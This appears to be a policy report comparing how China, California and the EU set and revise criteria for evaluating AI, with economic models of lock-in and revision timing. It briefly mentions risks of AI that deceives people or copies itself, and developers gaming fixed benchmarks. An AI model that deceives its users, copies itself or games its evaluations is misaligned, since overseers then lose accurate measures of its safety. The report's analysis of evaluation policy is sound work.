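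In the 2024 document, TC260 also told companies to pay attention to long-term risks, including AI that could deceive people, copy itself or help make biological weapons. The main text of the 2025 standard leaves out this clause. The clause was only a warning, since TC260 had never attached a test to it, and neither version sets a pass mark for such abilities. A Chinese service can meet the 90 percent mark without anyone measuring how well its model can hack a company network, an ability that Britain's AI Security Institute tests directly.

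China fixed its threshold at 90 percent early and lets the test questions change. It recommends that companies update their question banks at least monthly and their keyword lists at least weekly, so new slang or a new way of tricking a model can enter the tests without a new edition of the standard. But scores from different months are not comparable, because a fall from 95 to 92 percent could mean a worse model or harder questions. The 2024 document also does not explain why the threshold is 90 percent.

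Companies including Baidu, Alibaba, Huawei and DeepSeek had a large part in drafting the national standard, alongside universities and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. Their involvement probably made the tests more practical, but it also let the companies influence the thresholds they would have to meet. The letter "T" marks the standard as recommended rather than mandatory, but the text is meant to support the government's filing process, so companies have a strong reason to follow it. CSET's editor doubts that the government can enforce the stricter measures while Chinese companies are competing so hard and releasing new models so quickly.

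### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers of models that take more than 10^26 computing operations to train. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must each publish a "frontier AI framework" explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, but the law sets no technical criteria for doing so.

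SB 53 requires a developer's framework to describe how the developer incorporates national and international standards and the industry's agreed best practices. The law does not name any standards or require a developer to adopt one. But a developer must follow its own framework, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation. So if a developer writes in its framework that it will follow NIST's voluntary advice on benchmarks, it is legally required to do so.

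Letting a developer refer to whatever guidance exists, and add new guidance when it appears, solves the problem of a missing standard. It also gives a cautious lawyer a reason to promise very little. A statement such as "We consider relevant standards" would be much safer for the company than a commitment to use a particular method, but much less useful to anyone else.

Developers must review their frameworks at least once a year and publish any material change, with their reasons, within 30 days. This lets them replace an outdated test in weeks, but it also lets them weaken a threshold that their next model is about to cross. Disclosing such a change may embarrass the developer, but it does not stop the release.

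SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to assess, by 1 January 2027 and every year after, whether the law's definitions of a frontier model and of the developers it covers still fit the technology. The department must consider scientific evidence and widely accepted standards. The definition of a frontier model could become outdated if, for instance, a better training method produced an equally dangerous model with a tenth of the computing, which would put it below the threshold of 10^26 operations.

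The department can only recommend a change, and the legislature has to pass it. This requirement is still stronger than the review date in ITSEC, because a named agency has to do the review and report every year. But California could spend several years with a threshold that its own experts consider outdated.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a study of SB 53 for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains the reasoning behind the law. Lawmakers who act too early may entrench bad policies, and those who wait may leave people exposed to serious risks. SB 53 is meant to produce evidence for later laws by making companies disclose what they do and giving the government ways to check.

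The study supports this approach but argues that much depends on early decisions about details. California still has to decide which companies the rules should cover, how detailed a framework must be and which incident reports officials should look at first. The study expects these choices to shape the state's policy for years. It also recommends that California strengthen the organisations that evaluate AI and ensure that officials receive enough information about serious incidents.

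Some of the people involved in the study now have a stake in the outcome. One of its writers has since joined Anthropic, another works for the state office that receives the incident reports, and an adviser has joined OpenAI. Their practical knowledge is useful, but others are more likely to argue that the whole approach is too weak.

Compliance checking is the least developed part of these laws. SB 53 requires a developer to describe how it uses outside evaluators, but not to hire any. By October 2026, California and dozens of countries wanted mandatory audits, according to *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all* (News From The States, 2026). Auditors will then need more specific criteria than the ones each company wrote for itself. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks, so they are likely to need such criteria too.

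### Speed, control and what companies did meanwhile

| | EU, high-risk systems | EU, general-purpose models | China | California |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | In force August 2024 | In force August 2024 | In force August 2023 | Signed September 2025 |
| First usable criteria | October 2026, one topic | July 2025 | February 2024 | January 2026 |
| Time taken | 26 months | 11 months | 6 months | 3 months |
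| Who writes them | CEN and CENELEC's committee | Independent experts | TC260, with companies | Each developer |
| Who can revise them | CEN and CENELEC; the Commission decides whether to cite the result | The AI Office organises a revision | TC260 and the standards agency | Each developer; the legislature for definitions |
| Specific pass marks | None so far | Developers set their own | Yes | Developers set their own |

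The faster routes required fewer parties to agree. In California, a developer only had to agree to its own text, while a European Standard needs the support of most national standards bodies. The texts written quickly also differ in usefulness. A buyer can more easily compare two European companies certified against the same quality standard than two developers whose Californian frameworks set different thresholds.

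Companies responded differently while they waited. Several American AI developers had published safety frameworks before SB 53, so much of their work was checking these against the new law. In China, companies could use the 2024 document for their assessments while some helped draft its successor. European companies could start preparing for the quality standard in late 2025, when its draft went out for comment, but they had much less guidance on accuracy or robustness.

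Clancy (2026), in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act*, reported that banks, which use AI for purposes such as deciding who gets a loan, welcomed the delay to the act's rules for high-risk systems. But from August, banks still had to tell customers when they were talking to a chatbot.

### Was the EU right to delay?

Companies had a fair complaint about the original date. Without standards, a small company selling software that ranks applicants would have had to pay lawyers and engineers to guess what "appropriate" accuracy meant, and might have had to redo the work a year later. A large competitor could have afforded this much more easily. Authorities in different countries might also have judged the same software differently.

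Missing standards would also have forced some manufacturers to use outside assessors. Certain product laws let a company assess its own product if it follows harmonised standards. If the product contains high-risk AI, the company keeps this option only if it has also followed standards or common specifications that cover all the AI Act's requirements for the system. No company could have done that in August 2026. There were also too few approved assessors and national authorities, so enforcing the law on time would have been difficult even if the standards had been ready.

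The delay harms people outside these companies. If faulty software rejects an applicant in 2027, the applicant will not have the Act's protections, even though the company could have kept logs, tested for bias and arranged human oversight without a European Standard. EU anti-discrimination law still applies, but the applicant would find it harder to prove what happened if the company kept no records.

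The less obvious drawback comes from the exemption for existing systems. High-risk duties apply to a system on the market before the start date only if its maker significantly changes the design afterward. The European Parliament and Council clarified that the exemption covers every later copy of the same model. If the company sells its first copy of the ranking software in November 2027, it can keep selling identical copies for years without meeting the duties. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by August 2030, but private employers' systems have no such deadline.

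So a 16-month delay also exempts new products released during that time. AI companies update their software often, which should eventually bring many of these products under the Act. But some companies may put off an improvement to keep the exemption, much as OpenSSL's developers left a fault in place to keep their certificate.

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, criticises the delay from the opposite direction, arguing that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the Omnibus delayed the law without fixing it, making changes "more cosmetic than real". The criticism is partly fair, since the requirements on accuracy and robustness will be just as vague in December 2027 unless the standards make them clearer. But the Omnibus did make some substantive changes, such as narrowing the definition of a safety component and simplifying paperwork for smaller companies.

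On balance, some delay was justified, because the Act allowed less time for writing standards than the work normally takes. Delaying every high-risk duty was harder to justify. Parliament and the member states could have started with duties that companies can meet without new measurements, such as keeping logs and giving users clear instructions, and postponed the duties on accuracy and robustness. Britain did something similar when it wrote only part of its code for connected devices into law. The EU could also have kept August 2026 as the cut-off for the exemption, so that a product launched during the delay would have to comply once the duties began.

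## The arguments for publishing first and for waiting

The EU had to postpone legal duties because its standards were late, but standards written too early can also do damage. People who work on AI evaluation disagree about which risk is greater, and about whether national or international bodies should write the standards.

### Four positions on AI criteria

Britain's AI Security Institute has long worked on the view that a national body should publish early and revise. Before it changed its name in February 2025, it called model evaluation "a new and rapidly evolving science" and said it routinely iterated. In August 2026, CEPA, a think tank that studies relations between Europe and the United States, praised the institute, reporting that it had found more than a dozen weaknesses in GPT-5 that could have helped users develop biological weapons, and that none remained by the time OpenAI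 released the model. The institute did this without waiting for an international standard. But this is better evidence for testing early than for publishing criteria early, since OpenAI needed to know about the weaknesses whether or not the criteria were public.

The main objection is that companies will face conflicting rules. CEPA itself warns that competing national standards could leave companies with "a patchwork of overlapping evaluation regimes". *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, a 2026 article on the OECD's AI policy site, argues that evaluations that vary little between regions would cut costs and help new companies enter the market.

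In *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'*, Pistillo (2025) also prefers international work. Pistillo, who works for the evaluation company Apollo Research, wants standards bodies to agree on the smaller abilities a model needs before it can do something dangerous. For example, a model that cannot stick to a plan could not carry out a long attack on a company's network. Developers could then watch for the same warning signs instead of each defining its own.

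People who favour national action can reply that international bodies are slow and usually need to start from someone else's text. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* compares three groups that could write AI standards.

| Group | Responsiveness | Legitimacy | Expertise | Example of a suitable subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like-minded countries, through their AI institutes | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds |
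| The same countries and China | Medium | Medium | High | Plans for responding to incidents |
| The ISO/IEC committee on AI | Low | High | Low | Shared vocabulary |

These ratings are judgements rather than measurements. The institutes could also add to the committee's expertise by advising their countries' delegates. The policy paper also suggests that a small group could write a standard first and submit it to ISO and IEC later, as the sponsors of the Common Criteria did.

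Some industry leaders want one country to lead. According to CEPA, OpenAI's Sam Altman has called for a US-led forum to set standards, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supports creating a US standards body. A US-led process would probably produce a standard sooner than ISO could, but other governments would have less reason to trust it. Herbie Bradley, who helped set up the British institute, doubts that any single outside evaluator could set global standards.

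A compromise is to agree on methods and reporting but let each country choose its own thresholds. The nine governments that signed the Paris Declaration on AI safety and security in November 2026 took roughly this approach. The *five-step roadmap* supports part of this compromise, because it calls for standardised evaluations even where some countries make them mandatory and others leave them voluntary.

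The best reply is that a threshold means little without a test method. Two countries could both restrict models that "can break into a hardened network" but end up restricting different models, if one allows a single attempt and the other allows ten. They have to agree on the number of attempts, or at least report it, before anyone can compare their thresholds. Even with a common method, a developer that sells worldwide may have to satisfy the strictest country, but that is still cheaper than running a different set of tests for each one.

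Others think measurement is too poor to standardise yet. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Under the radar* (2024) found no consensus on what "evaluation" meant for the large models behind chatbots, or on a standard set of methods. In February 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that best practice for testing whole AI systems was not yet settled. The Network's governments have still all backed shared guidance, but they left agents out of it, which amounts to waiting on the hardest subject.

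Many developers write their own criteria, so waiting does not leave them without any. Pistillo reports complaints that these criteria are too vague. For instance, OpenAI's 2023 framework referred to "meaningfully improved assistance" with dangerous weapons, and reasonable people could disagree about whether a model provided it.

Measurement may also never catch up. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the length of tasks agents can complete alone doubles about every four months. Insurers usually set prices from records of past losses, but those records would soon be out of date. It instead recommends testing agents directly and revising standards quickly. It cites Underwriters Laboratories, which American insurers founded in 1894 to deal with the new dangers of electricity. The lead author works for a company that insures AI, so he has an interest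 in standards that make AI easier to insure, but the problem with old data affects governments too.

### How lock-in happens

The economic argument against publishing too early is that people may get stuck with the result. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) gives the typewriter keyboard as an example. Remington's mechanics had nearly finished the QWERTY layout by the end of 1873. It grew out of attempts to stop the metal arms that printed the letters from jamming. By the mid-1890s better machines had removed the need for it, but people had begun learning to touch-type on QWERTY. Because typists could not easily retrain and manufacturers could change their keys cheaply, other manufacturers adopted QWERTY.

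David identified three conditions that together caused this lock-in. All three also apply to evaluation criteria:

- **Parts that have to fit together.** A typist needs a familiar keyboard, and a buyer needs a rating that matches the criteria in the contract.
- **Economies of scale.** QWERTY became cheaper to use as more people learned it, and laboratories get faster as they evaluate more products under the same criteria.
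- **Investments that are hard to reverse.** Typists had spent time on training, and vendors spend money on design documents for a particular set of criteria.

*Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) showed how a series of sensible choices can lead to a poor result. The table shows how much the next user would benefit from each option, depending on how many people have already chosen it. The numbers come from *Path Dependence*, an account of the debate by the economic historian Puffert.

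| Earlier users of the same option | 0 | 30 | 60 | 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | 10 | 13 | 16 | 19 |
| Option B | 4 | 13 | 22 | 31 |

A is worth 10 to the first user and B is worth 4, so the first user chooses A. This makes A slightly better for the next user, while B is still worth only 4, so everyone chooses A. After 90 users, A is worth 19 to the next user, but B would have been worth 31 if the same people had chosen it. In AI evaluation, A could be a benchmark that is easy to run today, and B a test of agents that becomes useful only after evaluators have practised with it.

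The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis disputed how often this happens. According to Puffert, they argued that if people can see that B will be better, its owner can profit by paying early users to try it, and that staying with A is efficient if switching would cost more than it gained. They also found that the experiments favouring QWERTY's main rival, the Dvorak keyboard, were dubious, and cited studies that put its advantage at only 2 to 6 percent.

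Their argument works best when people know which option will turn out better. With AI criteria they often don't, because nobody has much evidence on which tests predict harm. A government could still pay for early trials of a promising test, much as the US Computer Security Center evaluated products for free.

David (2000), in *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for 'historical economics'*, replied that the cost of escaping a bad standard may have been avoidable in the first place. David advised governments to keep options open for longer than impatient companies would like and gather better information in the meantime. Waiting also has drawbacks, so the right time to commit depends on how quickly new evidence arrives.

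Whether a government should publish first depends on where the evidence will come from. It can wait for evidence from laboratory research, but if the evidence comes mainly from using the criteria, as it did with the Orange Book, the government will learn more by publishing a provisional version than by waiting.

Lock-in should also be weaker for some AI tests than it was for the Orange Book. An evaluator can rerun an automated benchmark in days if the old models are still available, while an Orange Book vendor might have had to redesign its product. Laws and contracts that cite a particular test are harder to change.

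### Moving too slowly or too quickly

In *Installed Base and Compatibility* (1986), Farrell and Saloner studied what happens when a new standard competes with one that people already use. The first people to switch bear most of the temporary disadvantage of being incompatible with everyone else. Each may therefore wait for the others, even if they would all be better off switching, a problem called "excess inertia". For example, the first developer to report results under new AI criteria has no other developer's results to compare with its own.

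The opposite problem is "excess momentum", in which people switch too readily because they ignore the harm to those they leave behind. If the large AI developers all move to a new test, a hospital that chose its system using the old test can no longer compare it with newer systems, but the developers do not bear that loss. Users' resistance to a revision, or their rush to adopt it, is therefore weak evidence of whether the revision is worthwhile.

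*The Real Options Approach to Standardization* (Gaynor and Bradner, 2001) suggests a way to reduce both problems. An option is the right, but not the obligation, to do something later. It is worth more when the future is uncertain, because the holder can take advantage of good outcomes and decline bad ones. Gaynor and Bradner recommend starting with a simple standard made of separate parts, so that its authors can replace one part and keep the rest.

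They borrow a formula from research on computer design. If splitting a system into parts takes no extra work, a system with *j* parts is worth √*j* times as much as one built as a single piece, so four parts would double its value. But splitting does take extra work, because somebody must check that the parts still work together. Reviewers of the draft Federal Criteria had this worry about combining its many small components.

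Gaynor and Bradner also want users to choose between competing standards. They cite OSI, a set of network standards developed by ISO that lost to the Internet's own protocols despite support from the major vendors and governments. This shows that official agreement does not guarantee use. But competition is riskier for safety criteria, because developers may choose whichever test is easiest to pass.

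### Who gets their way in ISO and IEC

A country that waits for an international standard may also have little say in it. In *Product Standards in Transatlantic Trade and Investment*, Büthe and Witte (2004) report a 2002–2003 survey of about 1,500 manufacturing firms in the United States and four European countries. Only 7 percent of American firms usually knew about a relevant ISO project by its first stage, compared with 12 percent of German firms. By the public inquiry, the shares were 70 and 85 percent. Firms that learn about a project late have to challenge an agreement others have already reached.

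The study attributes the gap to how each country organises its standards work. Germany has one main standards body, DIN, which passes news from ISO to companies and combines their views into a single position. The United States has hundreds of bodies, some of which publish competing standards for the same product. Firms in the United States were twice as likely as firms in Germany to have existing practices that differed from proposed international standards at least half the time.

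American officials often blamed ISO's rule of one vote per country, but Büthe and Witte found that it played no significant role. This is partly because members rejected only 112 of the 3,563 drafts that reached the first formal vote from 1998 to 2001, or about 3 percent, according to ISO. The important arguments were usually over before that vote. The British code that became ISO/IEC 17799 was an exception, probably because it took the fast track.

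Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli later extended this research to more than 2,000 firms and over 200 interviews. In The Regulatory Review's *The Privatization of Regulation in the World Economy* (2011), they report that Europeans tend to prevail in product standards and Americans in financial reporting. In both fields, the winners hear about proposals early and present a unified position. The size of a country's economy does not explain the pattern. *The Politics of Nuts and Bolts—and Nanotechnology*, a chapter of their book, also concludes that ISO and IEC procedures favor those who get involved early.

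The survey is more than 20 years old and relies on manufacturers' self-reports, so it may not describe AI standards well. But the Network's guidance, which NAAIMES built on NIST AI 800-2, fits the survey's findings. The NIST draft gave the United States the kind of early, single position that American manufacturers lacked in ISO. There is therefore less need to choose between national and international work, because publishing a national draft is one of the better ways to influence an international one.

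### How often to revise

A simple model helps show what the right interval between revisions depends on. Both the model and its numbers were invented for this report.

Suppose each revision costs *F*, including the work for developers and evaluators. The yearly harm from outdated criteria starts at zero after a revision and grows by *c* each year. If the body revises every *T* years, the harm averages *cT*/2 a year and revisions cost *F*/*T* a year:

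average yearly cost = *F*/*T* + *cT*/2

Revising more often reduces the harm but increases the cost of revisions. The total is lowest when the two parts are equal, which gives:

*T* = √(2*F*/*c*)

With *F* = 4 and *c* = 2, the best interval is two years. If the criteria go out of date four times as fast (*c* = 8), it drops to one year.

| Years between revisions | Yearly cost if *c* = 2 | Yearly cost if *c* = 8 |
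|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8.5 | 10 |
| 1 | 5 | 8 |
| 2 | 4 | 10 |
| 5 | 5.8 | 20.8 |

Choosing a somewhat wrong revision interval does not matter much. When *c* = 8, revising every two years is only 25% worse than revising every year. A five-year interval, like the one NIST used for DES, is tolerable when criteria age slowly but very bad when they age fast.

In the model, separating the parts of a text can also lower the total cost. Suppose a vocabulary costs 4 to revise and has a *c* of 0.5, while a list of tests costs 1 to revise and has a *c* of 8. The body should revise the vocabulary every four years and the tests every six months, at a total cost of 6 a year. If both are in one document that the body can revise only as a whole, the lowest cost is about 9.2 a year.

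The model does not account for uncertainty about *c*, which a body does not know in advance. It also leaves out the possibility that progress comes in jumps, which would make it better to revise after a major new model than on a fixed date. And if harm grows faster each year, as the rapid growth in agents' abilities might suggest, long intervals are even worse than the table shows.

Another is gaming, since a test may lose its value faster once developers train for it. This favours shorter intervals or private questions.

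Keeping results comparable is a reason to revise less often. If every revision also destroys comparisons worth 5, the total loss per revision rises from 4 to 9, and with *c* = 2 the best interval rises from two years to three. Another assumption of the model is that each revision brings the criteria fully up to date and never makes them worse.

### Whether revision weakens criteria

People can also revise criteria to weaken them on purpose. A developer might ask for a higher danger threshold just before its new model reaches the current one, or a government might drop a test that embarrasses a company it wants to support.

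Governments' priorities change. Yoo (2026) finds in *The Role of Standards in Enabling the AI Stack* that policymakers in the United States, the EU, Britain and Australia are shifting their focus from harm towards productivity and innovation, while still managing risk. Abdu and Jacobs argue in a law journal article that recent American policies have exposed politics that evaluation standards used to hide. They cite President Trump's order on "woke AI" and a plan to use standards to promote "American values". Loosening some criteria may be sensible, but a body that can easily revise its criteria is also easier to pressure.

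Outside experts can have interests too. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) recommend new security standards in *AI Security Priorities* and disclose that some of them work for companies that could profit from those standards. RAND, the research organisation that reviewed the paper, told its reviewers about these interests and asked whether the recommendations had been affected. Bodies that write AI criteria could do the same with proposed revisions.

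Freezing the text is not a reliable defence, because a fixed test becomes weaker if developers learn to pass it. Criteria creep can also change what a frozen text requires, as it did with the Orange Book.

Four safeguards would make weakening harder:

- **Version numbers** let readers see which criteria a model met, so a developer cannot present a pass under easier rules as a pass under the old ones. They do not show which version is better.
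- **Fixed review dates** make it harder to time a change to suit one model. Somebody still has to carry out the review, which nobody did when ITSEC's provisional period ended.
- **Published reasons** let outsiders challenge a change. They are most useful if the body also publishes its evidence and says who asked for the change.
- **Overlap periods**, in which evaluators use the old and new versions together, show how much of a change in scores comes from the test.

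For example, suppose an old model scores 60 and a new model scores 70 on a test of refusing dangerous requests. On the revised test, they score 75 and 85. The revised test is evidently easier, and the new model still scores 10 points higher. Without the old model's score on the revised test, the new model's developer could compare 85 with 60 and advertise a 25-point improvement.

*Toward a better evaluations ecosystem*, a forum post, makes a similar proposal, in which AI companies would agree on how to run public benchmarks and jointly report results for current and retired models. Testing two versions costs more, but for automated tests the extra cost should usually be small compared with the cost of developing a model. There is no point, however, in keeping an old test that marks correct answers wrong.

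These safeguards do more to expose the weakening of criteria than to prevent it. A stronger rule would let a body tighten its criteria at any time but loosen them only at a scheduled review, after an overlap period. The drawback is that a requirement that turned out to be needlessly strict would stay in force until the next review, though this would usually be tolerable with reviews every year or two.
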